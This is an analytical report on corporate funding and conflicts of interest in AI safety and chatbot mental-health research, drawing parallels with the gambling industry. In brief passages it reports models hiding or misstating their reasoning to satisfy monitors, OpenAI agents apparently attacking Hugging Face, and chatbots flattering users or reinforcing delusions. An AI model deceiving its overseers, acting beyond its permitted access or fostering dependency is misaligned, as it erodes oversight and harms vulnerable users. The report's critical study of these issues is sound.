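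Staff at AI companies have been even more direct about the risks. *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Jacob Coxon publicly resigned from Anthropic in September over concerns that AI could cause human extinction. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) quotes Anthropic's alignment lead as writing that month that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe". By contrast, the British gambling industry's main trade body often denies any evidence of harm from advertising.

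Companies can publish bad news and still show agenda bias. Strauss and colleagues object that companies' reports on how people use their models focus on malicious users, such as fraudsters and malware writers, and ignore harm from ordinary commercial use. This comes closer to the gambling industry's focus on the problem customer, since it presents the company as the victim of misuse. A warning about future models may also cost a company less than evidence that its current chatbot injures people, because people can't sue over injuries that haven't happened yet.

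Companies' commitments are also weaker than their warnings. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models became too dangerous. Anthropic and OpenAI have said they support the option of a slowdown, but only if competitors in several countries stop at the same time and everyone can verify it. A company might reasonably fear that pausing alone would let a less careful competitor take the lead, but with this condition, its support for a slowdown doesn't currently require it to do anything.

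### Control over what staff publish

Stein-Perlman credits companies with paying safety researchers and giving them powerful models to work on, but says they also reduce the value of the research by making staff publish less. In the best-known example, the *Financial Times* journalists Heikkilä and Morris reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had tightened its review of papers and was holding back some strategic work on generative AI for six months. The company replied that its new rules preserved its teams' ability to publish.

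Strauss and colleagues found a steep fall in the number of generative AI papers from Google DeepMind between 2023 and 2024. They mention two possible reasons: competition and the company's shift from research laboratory to developer of Gemini, Google's main AI product. But the number of papers from Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and the University of Washington also fell notably, so new rules at one company can't explain the whole pattern. In the Index, Google DeepMind's papers on extreme risks fell only from 13 to 11 over the same period.

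In practice, a rule against helping competitors is hard to apply without also holding back reports of danger, because research that makes a model safer often makes it more capable as well. Delaney and colleagues expect honesty research to be valuable enough that companies may keep some of it to themselves. A reviewer who blocks such a paper to protect a trade secret also withholds a safety result.

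Companies can also restrict what employees say outside papers. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers criticised Meta for enforcing an agreement that forbids criticism of the company, despite having a reasonable written whistleblowing policy.

In the most serious recent dispute, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, in October 2026. In a letter to the company's safety oversight groups, they wrote that OpenAI's communication about their dismissal had made colleagues less willing to speak openly. Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR about the Hugging Face break-in, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni had worked with other companies on keeping AI systems possible to monitor and, according to the letter, had removed sensitive details before sharing anything.

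OpenAI replied that the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It did not describe the information, so outsiders can't judge who is right. A company needs some rules about confidential material, and an employee can break them with good intentions. But an outside investigation depends on what staff feel free to say, and these dismissals could make others more cautious even if OpenAI's account is accurate.

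Other researchers have left by choice. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reported that several safety researchers publicly quit OpenAI and Anthropic within a week in February 2026. Coxon also resigned that September. These resignations show that some insiders distrust their companies, but a resignation over the pace of development is not evidence that anyone suppressed a paper.

Mills described unpublished findings after speaking to more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. They said that the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning or gave a false account of it to satisfy human monitors, and many employees doubted that the companies could release such models safely. OpenAI responded that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that it had delayed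 training a recent model to improve security.

Anonymous sources who talk to a journalist may be more worried than their colleagues, and both companies have discussed similar problems in public. Still, outsiders cannot check the claims about internal tests unless the companies publish the results or let others examine the models.

Safety researchers have some power over their employers, because companies compete for a small number of experts and a poor reputation for safety makes hiring harder. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) describes leading researchers who are using this power to change OpenAI and Anthropic from within. But if the researchers most determined to publish unwelcome results are also the most likely to resign, later papers will come from those who were more comfortable staying, even if no manager blocks a paper.

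## Research on emotional reliance on chatbots

AI companies publish little about how their products affect users' behaviour, but OpenAI has released two substantial studies of emotional reliance on chatbots. People who turn to a chatbot for company or comfort can come to rely on it emotionally, and some feel distressed when they can't use it. This is probably the AI problem most similar to gambling. People choose to use the product, most seem unharmed, and a small group uses it heavily. Researchers can look for the cause of harm in the people affected, in the product's design, or in both.

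### A four-week trial of ChatGPT

OpenAI carried out both studies with the MIT Media Lab and released them in March 2025. The first, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), was a randomised trial that asked 2,539 American adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Only 981 finished. The team randomly assigned people to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic, making nine groups of about 109 people each.

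Questionnaires measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use, which means compulsive use that damages other parts of life. For the same amount of use, people who had either the engaging or the neutral voice ended up slightly less lonely and less dependent than people who typed. Dependence was 0.11 points lower with the engaging voice than with text, on a scale from 1 to 5. These advantages faded among heavier users, for whom the neutral voice looked worse than text on two of the four measures.

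Heavier users did worse on all four measures. But nobody assigned them to heavy use, so their loneliness may have come first. People who had less social contact at the start tended to use the chatbot more, though the correlation was weak.

The phrase "for the same amount of use" matters because the design affected how long people talked. They averaged 6.16 minutes a day with the engaging voice, 5.56 with the neutral voice and 4.35 with text. If a design keeps people talking, and talking longer makes them dependent, an analysis that holds time constant leaves out that harm. The omission may be too small to reverse the result of this trial. Each extra standard deviation of daily use was associated with 0.10 points more dependence, so the engaging voice would have had to lengthen use by more than a standard deviation to cancel its advantage. With a product that people use for hours, the same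 adjustment could leave out much more of the harm.

The trial was also poorly suited to finding rare harm. If one user in 100 became seriously dependent, each group of 109 would contain about one such person. Even if that person's score rose by two points, the group's average would rise by only 0.02, which is smaller than any difference the trial detected between voice and text. Most participants had never used a companion chatbot, designed to act as a friend or partner, and their average use was barely above the five-minute minimum.

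Fang and colleagues did test the product, unlike research that only compares users with one another. But they varied the voice and the topic, and every group had ChatGPT's memory switched on, so the trial can't show whether memory or flattery makes people more dependent. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so the small overall fall in loneliness could have come from the time of year.

### Three million conversations

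In the second study, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) used a language model to check more than 3 million real conversations for emotional signs, such as a user seeking support or the chatbot using a pet name. They also surveyed 4,076 users and followed about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode over three months. Most of the heavy users showed most of the signs rarely or never. The signs were common among the top tenth, and for a few people they appeared in more than half of their conversations.

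The team could not tell whether the chatbot had drawn these people into emotional use or whether they would have sought it anyway. Everyone in the analysis used much the same product, so it could mainly find differences between users and could show little about the effects of the product's design. OpenAI could learn more by giving randomly chosen users a different version, but Phang and colleagues believe people should consent to any experiment on their emotional well-being. That is a good reason not to run such an experiment secretly, but it applies less to comparing conversations before and after an ordinary update.

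OpenAI controlled the data in both studies. Its staff analysed real conversations with an automated system that kept only the labels, which protected users' privacy but prevented outsiders from rechecking the results. The team published its labelling instructions, which others can reuse. In the trial, participants agreed to share their conversations, and OpenAI removed personal information before passing the data to MIT. Four of the trial's 11 authors worked at OpenAI. OpenAI and MIT registered their research questions in advance. The trial's acknowledgements list no funder, so readers can't tell from them who paid the $100 that each participant received for finishing.

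In a joint public summary, *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), OpenAI and the Media Lab describe the study as an analysis of "nearly 40 million" interactions, whereas the paper reports about 36 million automated checks on just over 3 million conversations. They also call emotional engagement "rare", but ChatGPT had more than 400 million weekly users at the time, so a problem affecting one in a thousand would affect more than 400,000 people.

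The summary attributes the effects partly to how people "choose to use the model" and partly to the model's behaviour. It encourages "responsible usage" and calls for responsible development. Fang and colleagues propose ways for platforms to recognise vulnerable users. They also suggest that a chatbot could become more distant as someone's use increases and encourage that person to see other people. Both studies consider users and design as possible causes, but they provide far more detail about users.

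### Research without OpenAI's records

Other researchers usually lack the company's records, so they test a chatbot's answers or read what its users post in public. Fortune (2025) reported on a RAND Corporation study funded by the National Institute of Mental Health, a US government agency. RAND examined how ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude respond to people who seek mental health support, and found that all three needed "further refinement". With a study like this, researchers can find faults in the product without deciding which users are vulnerable, but they don't measure what happens to users afterwards.

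*Frictionless Love* (2026) analyses 248,830 Reddit posts about AI companions and finds that signs resembling addiction vary with the role the chatbot plays. It recommends stricter rules for high-risk roles, such as romantic partner. However, the study can't separate the effects of a chatbot's design from differences between users, because people pick the role they want. Those who post about it on Reddit may also not be typical. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) criticises design more directly. It describes chatbots that exploit users' attachment and guilt by simulating investment in a relationship, and says this can be worst for people already prone to addictive behaviour.

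Some evidence concerns particular chatbot features. *Generative AI Chatbots Could Take Over Our Emotional Lives* cites research in which people preferred and trusted flattering answers but became less willing to take responsibility and repair conflicts with others. *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots*, a review, reports that users of the companion app Replika wrote about grief, anger and distress after the app removed erotic role play. This suggests that their attachment depended partly on a feature the company could switch off, and that a company can hurt people by removing a feature suddenly.

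Researchers studying delusions, a separate problem, have reached a similar view of the cause with even less data. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, hypothesize that a user's vulnerabilities interact with a chatbot's flattery and false statements. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* found seven articles on delusions, six of them conceptual. In the seventh, chatbots tested on simulated users reinforced delusions to varying degrees.

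These researchers put more weight on design than OpenAI's summary does, but hardly any dismiss users' vulnerability. The difference could come from their data rather than from funding. OpenAI has records of how millions of people differ, while public posts about companion apps come mostly from people strongly attached to products that companies designed to encourage attachment.

### OpenAI's grants

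In December 2025 OpenAI offered outside researchers up to $2 million for work on AI and mental health, in grants of $5,000 to $100,000. In its call for proposals, OpenAI (2025) listed nine example topics, including how people express distress in different cultures, how therapists use AI, how a chatbot should talk to teenagers or grieving people, and whether safeguards work in slang and less common languages. It did not name flattery, memory or targets for how much people use the product, though it said it would consider other topics.

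Many of these topics concern the product. Unlike research on problem gamblers, they cover how a chatbot should answer someone who is already in distress. But they leave out how the product might create reliance, so a researcher could study all nine without learning why some people talk to ChatGPT for hours.

OpenAI's *Funding grants for new research into AI and mental health* (2025) says that a panel of internal researchers and experts would choose the grant recipients, and that useful results would inform the company's own safety work. The program received more than 1,000 applications and had enough money to fund 20 at the maximum grant size.

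OpenAI's *Funding grants for new research into AI and teen development* (2026) is a second, larger and broader programme. It offers $5 million, with up to $1 million per project, for research on people aged 13 to 17. It invites work on "design choices" and on how outcomes vary with time spent. A study of flattery or memory would fit easily, though the programme mentions neither. Applicants must declare industry funding and other conflicts, and one criterion is whether a project can produce trustworthy findings even if they are unfavourable to AI companies.

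OpenAI still chooses the projects. It may prefer research involving ChatGPT, and it considers how well a proposal complements its internal research. That preference could bring more scrutiny of its own product, so it isn't obviously self-serving. A more serious weakness is that grant winners must report to OpenAI, including early findings where appropriate, but don't have to publish. The company encourages publication, and its call for proposals includes no right to block it. Even so, a researcher who hopes for another grant could report an unwelcome result to OpenAI and never publish it.

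### Responsibility in policy and in court

Company policy puts more responsibility on users than the research does. Maitra, Lang and Hernández Jurado (2025), in *How Shifting Responsibility for AI Harms Undermines Democratic Accountability*, quote OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, telling the US Senate that the company wanted to trust adults "to be responsible with the tool". They also describe warnings on companion apps, such as Character.ai's reminder that the chatbot isn't a real person and Replika's warning that its AI isn't equipped to give advice. Maitra and colleagues accept that such warnings can be sensible and that users have some responsibility, but they object that public debate can cover only so much, so focusing on users' conduct takes attention away from design and regulation.

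Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI that August. They allege that the company put engagement ahead of safety when it designed ChatGPT, and that the chatbot drew their son away from the people who supported him (Los Angeles Times, 2025). In its November response, OpenAI argued that to the extent anything "caused" the death, Adam's "misuse" and "unauthorized use" of ChatGPT had caused or contributed to it, Futurism reports. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) adds that the company cited risk factors from before he used ChatGPT and said the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. The family's lawyer replied that Adam had used the chatbot "in the very way it was programmed to act" (Carrier Management, 2025).

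These are claims by opposing sides in a lawsuit, not research findings. A defendant's lawyers make whatever arguments might limit its liability, and the parents' complaint is equally one-sided. OpenAI says in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the complaint quoted the chats selectively and that the company gave the court the full transcripts under seal. Even if OpenAI is right about the earlier risk factors, the design may still have contributed, since vulnerable people may be the ones it is most likely to harm.

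The filing matters to research funding because it shows what OpenAI stands to lose. Six days later the company announced its mental health grants, so it was choosing which studies of chatbots and distress to fund while arguing in court that its chatbot had not caused a death. OpenAI now has more to lose. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, report that eight state attorneys general sued the company in October 2026. The attorneys general mainly allege that OpenAI made unfounded claims of safety, but also that its chatbot built dependency through flattery and imitation of human emotion.

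OpenAI also added parental controls to ChatGPT in September 2025, soon after the Raine lawsuit. Parents can limit how their teenagers use the chatbot and receive an alert if a teenager seems to be in distress. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) describes tests that simulate long conversations about mental health, continued training to recognise distress, and a planned option for adults to name someone to be notified if they need support. The company says it does this work independently of any litigation. The timing of the parental controls suggests outside pressure, though OpenAI may well have been working on them already.

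These measures do much more than a slogan like "When the Fun Stops, Stop". Training and testing change what the chatbot does, whatever the user decides. Parental controls and trusted contacts still depend on another person to act, and someone who relies on a chatbot because they are isolated may have nobody to name as a contact.

### The comparison with gambling

In *AI Literacy Is a Deflection of Responsibility*, a letter to a clinical journal, Jutla argues that the gambling industry steered research away from its own practices and towards people who gamble too much. Jutla worries that calls for "AI literacy", or teaching people how chatbots work, could do the same for chatbot companies, which gain when users trust the product and keep paying for it. Claims Journal's *If AI Is Addictive, Where Does The Responsibility Lie* (2026) draws a parallel with tobacco instead and favours shared responsibility,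 but notes that urging individuals to use moderation has not been enough for other addictions.

One objection is that a company can make its chatbot less flattering and also teach people not to trust it unquestioningly. Defenders of the Reno model of responsible gambling answered their critics similarly. The strength of this objection depends on whether both kinds of measure are studied and adopted.

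The medical comparison is weaker because gambling disorder is an established diagnosis, while chatbot addiction is not. *The role of artificial intelligence in general, and large language models specifically*, by addiction researchers, criticizes even the term "ChatGPT addiction". The incentives also differ. A casino earns more each time a customer loses, but a chatbot company that charges a flat monthly fee pays for the computing behind every extra hour of conversation. It still benefits if attachment keeps people subscribed, and selling advertising would give it a more direct reason to keep them talking.

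The parallel with gambling research is strongest for the language of responsible use and control of the data, both of which are documented. The claim that company money has steered chatbot research towards vulnerable users is still conjecture. Gambling researchers have described in interviews how funders set their questions, whereas OpenAI's first mental health grants are less than a year old. OpenAI could make the claim testable by publishing how many of the 1,000 or more proposals it received would have studied flattery, memory or time spent, and how many of those it funded.

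## Outside research paid for by AI companies

OpenAI's mental health grants are a small part of what technology companies pay outside researchers. The best counts of this money cover computer science and AI in general. They describe the setting in which safety researchers work but don't report funding for safety research separately.

### Professors and papers with company money

For *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla searched the websites and CVs of 267 computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto in about 2020. They could establish the funding of 149 professors, and 77 of these (52%) had at some point received a grant or award from a large technology company. The other 118 had published too little information to tell. The share among all 267 could therefore be anywhere from 29%, if none of the 118 had received such funding,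 to 73%, if all of them had.

Among professors who had written about AI ethics and whose funding was known, 58% (19 of 33) had company money. The share was the same among all professors who worked on AI (48 of 83), so these figures don't suggest that companies take a special interest in people who study the ethics of their products. When past jobs and student funding are also counted, 84% of all professors with known ties had some link to a company, as did 97% of those who wrote about ethics. A single summer internship long ago counts as a link, so these higher figures mainly show how common contact with the companies is. The four universities are also among the most prestigious in the field and may attract more company money than most.

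*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) recorded the funders acknowledged in 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences between 2018 and 2022.

| | Company funding | Other funding | No funding named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 4,801 | 25,190 | 19,820 |
| Median citations | 86 | 44 | 10 |
| h5-index | 570 | 893 | 380 |
| h5-index divided by papers | 12% | 4% | 2% |

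Gnewuch and Ruas describe the last row as the share of papers with a high citation impact. The h5-index is the largest number n for which n papers from a five-year period have at least n citations each. A company-funded paper therefore needed at least 570 citations to count as high-impact, while a paper with other funding needed at least 893.

Dividing the index by the number of papers also favours small groups. Suppose the most cited of 1,000 papers has 10,000 citations, the second 5,000, the third 3,333 and so on. Then 100 papers have at least 100 citations, so the index is 100 and the score is 10%. If four such groups are combined, 200 of the 4,000 papers have at least 200 citations, so the score falls to 5%, although the papers are just as good. Since other funders supported about five times as many papers as companies did, much of the gap between 12% and 4% may come from the difference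 in group size.

The medians don't have this problem, and they still show a typical company-funded paper getting about twice as many citations as one with other funding. Companies may choose researchers who are already successful. They also release tools that other researchers use and cite, such as Meta's programming library PyTorch. Funding explains little of the variation between papers. Gnewuch and Ruas report a correlation of 0.133 and treat it as 13.3% of the variation, but the usual calculation squares the correlation, which gives less than 2%.

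They also report that company-funded papers increasingly cite one another. This preference was small, about two percentage points above the average for the three groups, and the preference for citing papers in the same group was even stronger in the other two groups. Company-funded papers also cited newer work than papers with other funding, but only by about seven weeks.

Citations can't show whether money changed anyone's questions or conclusions. A paper that exposes a flaw in Google's model counts the same as one that praises it, and a paper by Google staff who thank no funder could count as unfunded. Funding statements also don't capture dependence on companies' products. *Collaboration or Corporate Capture* examined 100 papers from a leading language-processing conference in 2022. Of the 50 with only academic authors, 43 built on an already trained model, and companies had produced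 nearly all such models.

### Three grant programmes

Calls for proposals show more directly what companies want to pay for, because organisers have to state which topics interest them. Three company-funded programmes differ most in who runs them.

| | Superalignment Fast Grants | AI Safety Fund | Alignment Project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | $10 million | Over $10 million | Over £27 million |
| Donors | OpenAI, with Eric Schmidt | Four AI companies and several philanthropists | Governments, companies and philanthropists |
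| Run by | OpenAI | Meridian Institute, then an industry body | UK AI Security Institute |
| Main topics | Aligning superhuman AI | Dangerous abilities, AI agents | Preventing harm from misaligned AI |

OpenAI's *Superalignment Fast Grants* offered $100,000 to $2 million to academic laboratories, non-profits and individuals, and $150,000 fellowships to graduate students. OpenAI ran the programme in partnership with Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google. It was particularly interested in how a strong model learns from weaker human supervisors, how to interpret a model's internal calculations, and how AI could help people check the work of other AI. It also listed honesty, robustness and testing. None of the topics concerns the effects of ChatGPT on its users, though research on any of them could produce findings unwelcome to OpenAI. The announcement doesn't cover publication, and OpenAI put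 the detailed terms on a separate page.

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and are the main corporate donors to the AI Safety Fund. In its first round, the fund approached researchers itself and promised to make their results public, according to the Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*. It later published open calls on biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI agents. The fund's *RFP* (2024) on agents offered up to $500,000 for projects lasting a year or less. It said that criticism of the donors would not disqualify applicants. It also favoured open publication, except for results that could be dangerous or invade privacy, and gave applicants a template of the grant agreement in advance.

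The fund pays only for research on models that companies have already released. Outside researchers can usually test these without special permission, which makes them less dependent on the companies. But with this funding they can discover dangers only after a model is public.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 grantees, chosen from more than 100 proposals, who together received over $5 million. Judging by the titles, at least five projects concern biological or cyber threats. Two projects examine groups of interacting AI agents, a topic that hardly appears in the companies' own papers, so here company money helped fill a gap in company research. None of the titles mentions emotional reliance, discrimination or other effects on ordinary users.

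The fund began as arm's-length funding, meaning industry money managed by a body the industry does not control, in this case the independent Meridian Institute. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*, Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Forum has managed the fund directly since then. Researchers submitted their proposals while Meridian was in charge, but by the time the winners were announced in December, the fund was run by the Forum, which is the companies' own association. The change may not have affected any award, but it removed the main protection against interference. Britain's separation between gambling donors and gambling research had collapsed in a similar way in 2012.

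The Alignment Project is the largest of the three and the furthest from company control. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from advanced AI, launched it in July 2025 with £15 million. By February 2026, the programme had £27 million and had chosen its first 60 projects. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* puts OpenAI's contribution at £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total.

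The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* describes a two-stage selection process. Applicants first submit a short expression of interest, and shortlisted applicants then spend four weeks improving their proposals with the help of a research sponsor. According to Business Today (2026), OpenAI said its money would not influence this process. The timing makes that easier to believe, because the institute had published its research questions in July and planned to decide by November, months before OpenAI's grant became public. However, Anthropic and Amazon Web Services had backed the project from the start.

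Companies could also influence the project through the expert advisers who guide its research focus. The UK AI Security Institute's list of these advisers includes a visiting scientist at Google DeepMind. It describes another, Zico Kolter, only as a professor at Carnegie Mellon University. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* identifies him as a member of OpenAI's board, so his role is public, but an applicant wouldn't learn about it from the institute's list.

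All the project's research questions are about misaligned systems. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* covers how to prevent AI from taking actions that threaten collective security, and how to design AI that doesn't attempt them. A chatbot that works as its maker intended but leaves people dependent on it would probably fall outside the project's scope.

Company money may not explain the lack of research on users in all three programmes. A government body ran the Alignment Project, and the *Request for Proposals* from Open Philanthropy, a large grant-making foundation, covers similar ground: attacks on models, sophisticated misbehaviour, transparency and techniques that might work on superhuman AI. Perhaps most AI safety funders agree on which dangers are the most serious. The comparison is less convincing because philanthropy is not fully separate from the industry,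 as some donations for AI safety come from company staff and investors.

Other companies still run their own grants. Thinking Machines' *Safety Research Grants* offered model access and up to six months of support, with scheduled check-ins, for a round that closed in September 2026. The company planned to review all proposals within a week, which left little time for outside reviewers.

### FrontierMath and its contract

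A contract can affect research even when the funder leaves the researchers free to publish. In November 2024, Epoch AI, an organisation that studies AI progress, announced FrontierMath, a benchmark that compares AI models on a standard set of advanced mathematics problems. The problems were new and unpublished, so they should not have been in a model's training data. FrontierMath measures ability, but a company could sign the same kind of contract for a test of whether a model is dangerous.

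In December OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored just over 25% on the benchmark, while other companies' models and its own earlier ones had scored less than 2%. Epoch revealed only after that that OpenAI had supported the benchmark. Meyer (2025), in *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal*, reports that an Epoch contractor complained publicly the next month that the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about OpenAI's support.

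Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then explained that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. OpenAI had access to the problems and their solutions, except for 50 solutions that Epoch would keep to itself. Epoch could test any company's model and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else.

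Epoch also needed OpenAI's permission to name it publicly as the sponsor, so OpenAI controlled when the public learned who had paid for the test. Epoch asked before the November announcement and got an answer in time for the launch of o3. The contract did allow Epoch to tell contributors that an AI company was involved, but many didn't know, and Epoch accepts that it should have told them more systematically.

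Meyer reported that Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems. When Meyer's article appeared, OpenAI had not answered his question about whether it had used them to train o3. Even a company that keeps such a promise can benefit from owning a test, because it can run the test as often as it likes during development. Suppose a company builds 20 versions of a model, each with a one-in-four chance of solving any problem, and tests them all on 250 problems. By luck alone, the best version will score about 30%. A rival with an equally good model can expect 25% if Epoch tests it once. This example is hypothetical, not an account of what OpenAI did.

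Epoch intended the 50 held-back problems as an independent check, but it was still finalising them in January, so it could not have used them to confirm the score OpenAI announced in December. Besiroglu had described this set as unseen by OpenAI, but in its fuller account, Epoch said OpenAI would receive the problems and only the solutions would stay private.

Fifty problems are also a fairly weak check. A model that can solve a quarter of such problems will score between 14% and 36% (7 to 18 correct answers) about 95% of the time, so the comparison might well have missed a moderate advantage from seeing the other 250 problems.

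Epoch promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they take part, and to disclose such agreements publicly from the beginning. It also contacted the existing contributors individually. Readers could now treat o3's score with appropriate caution, and mathematicians could decide whether to work on the next set of problems, which OpenAI had already commissioned. But the disclosure came too late for anyone who would have refused to write the first set, and it did not change who owned the problems. o3's score matters less now, since the best models had reached 94% on FrontierMath by September 2026, according to the writer Benjamin Todd's review of AI forecasts.

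### Undisclosed affiliations in policy writing

Who the authors work for matters more in policy advice than in a benchmark, because readers rely more on the authors' judgement and can't ask for another test. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* identifies the article with five undisclosed company affiliations as *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*. That article's 17 authors argued that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before governments adopt far-reaching measures. One of the five affiliated authors was Meta's vice-president of AI research, and the others had co-founded AI or data companies such as World Labs and Databricks. Future regulation could affect all of these companies.

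A note added to the article in October 2024 disclosed that several authors had unlisted affiliations and said the article gave their personal views. It didn't name the authors or the companies, so readers still couldn't tell which authors had a stake in which companies.

Few policymakers will look up 17 authors' affiliations, although anyone could have found them with a quick search. The affiliations don't determine whether the article's argument for evidence is sound, but the article was about how much proof a government should need before it restricts companies like these. The gambling industry had also asked for very high standards of proof. However, the article also supported testing, incident reporting and considering transparency requirements, so it wasn't simply a case for leaving companies alone. Some of these measures could be costly for AI companies.

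*The Grey Hoodie Project* found 17 opinion articles on the social effects of AI in *Nature* and *Science*, ten of which had at least one author who had at some time received money from a large technology company. Some of those ties were probably too old to need declaring. Google itself has treated funding as a reason to doubt a group's work, questioning that of Campaign for Accountability because Oracle, a rival technology company, was paying for it.

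### The case for company money

Some safety research would be impossible without company support. Companies have outspent public funders on AI. *Collaboration or Corporate Capture* cites an estimate that in 2021 Google's funding of DeepMind alone exceeded all non-military AI funding in the United States. By another estimate, training a model of what was then a modest size cost well over $1.3 million, more than most academic groups can afford. Studying how a safety problem arises during training may require training several models and comparing them.

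Companies can also provide things that are hard to buy. The Alignment Project's supporters include Amazon Web Services and Anthropic, which offered computing resources. Company staff know which failures occur in practice, so their advice can keep an academic from spending two years on a problem that the newest models no longer have. *Collaboration or Corporate Capture* also cites a finding that industry funding lets academics study newer and more interesting topics.

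OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* also argues that no single organisation can make very advanced AI safe, and says the company wants to support approaches from outside the leading companies. Business Today quotes OpenAI as adding that outsiders can explore ideas that "may not align neatly with any one organisation's roadmap". This is a good reason to fund outside research, and also for OpenAI not to choose the projects, since its own staff are likely to favour ideas that suit its plans.

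Researchers' need for computing power and models is a stronger argument for company help than their need for money. In Gnewuch and Ruas's sample, public and non-profit funders supported 51% of papers and companies only 10%, so universities have other sources of money for AI research, even if the grants are sometimes too small for the most expensive experiments. A company could contribute computing time while someone else picks the projects, as in the Alignment Project. Access to models is harder to separate from the company's interests, because even a researcher with a public grant needs the company's permission to examine a model before its release.

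## Outside evaluators of AI models and their donors

In September 2026, the leaders of several AI companies promised to give some outsiders that permission. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Elon Musk and Sam Altman all called for embedded evaluators, outside organisations that work inside an AI company to assess its models and practices. Altman pledged to give them "employee-like access" at OpenAI. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), he made this pledge after details emerged of the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents.

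OpenAI's *strengthening safety with external testing* describes how, since GPT-4, the company has let independent groups test early versions of its models before release. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models secretly work against their developers, thinks tests shortly before release come too late. Its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that the Hugging Face incident arose much earlier in development, so testing a finished model could not have caught it. Some risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every internal use of a model, which outsiders can't check through a chat window.

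When an AI company pays for an outside evaluation of its own model, readers may suspect the evaluator of trying to please a customer. Evaluators who don't take the company's money mostly depend on donors, and many of the people most willing to fund AI evaluation made their money from AI.

### From pledge to contract

On 18 September the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of twelve research organisations, published an open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). More than 100 people signed at first, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, and the total later passed 200. Some signatories work for organisations that carry out evaluations. The signatories asked companies to use several evaluators with different expertise, none of them owned or governed by an AI company or paid according to what they find. They also said that evaluators should publish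 their methods and terms, have the same access as senior employees who do comparable work, and be protected from retaliation, including by funding that would continue after an unflattering report.

OpenAI announced its first agreements on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. A team of six from Apollo Research will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert their training or oversight. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest training run of its kind so far, and can set its own priorities within that run. Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception. Goodfire, an interpretability company, will analyse what happens inside models during training. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good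 Evaluators*, thinks its role looks a lot like contract work.

The terms differ between the four. This table compares the letter's conditions with terms that Transluce and Apollo have made public.

| | Open letter | OpenAI's agreements |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Equal to that of senior staff assessing similar risks | Transluce sees selected models, tests and records, and OpenAI decides on further requests |
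| Conversations with staff | Candid, direct and one to one | Apollo must involve OpenAI before substantive talks with staff who are not on an approved list |
| Publication | Findings and evidence, after a time-limited redaction process | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models |
| Payment | None that depends on the findings | Transluce takes none, but OpenAI covers the cost of computing |
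| Contact with the board | Prompt and unfiltered | Transluce can go directly to the board committee that oversees safety, which gets its full report |

OpenAI met the letter's conditions on payment and contact with the board fairly well, at least for Transluce, but the access it provided fell well short of Altman's pledge. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that the arrangement is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access.

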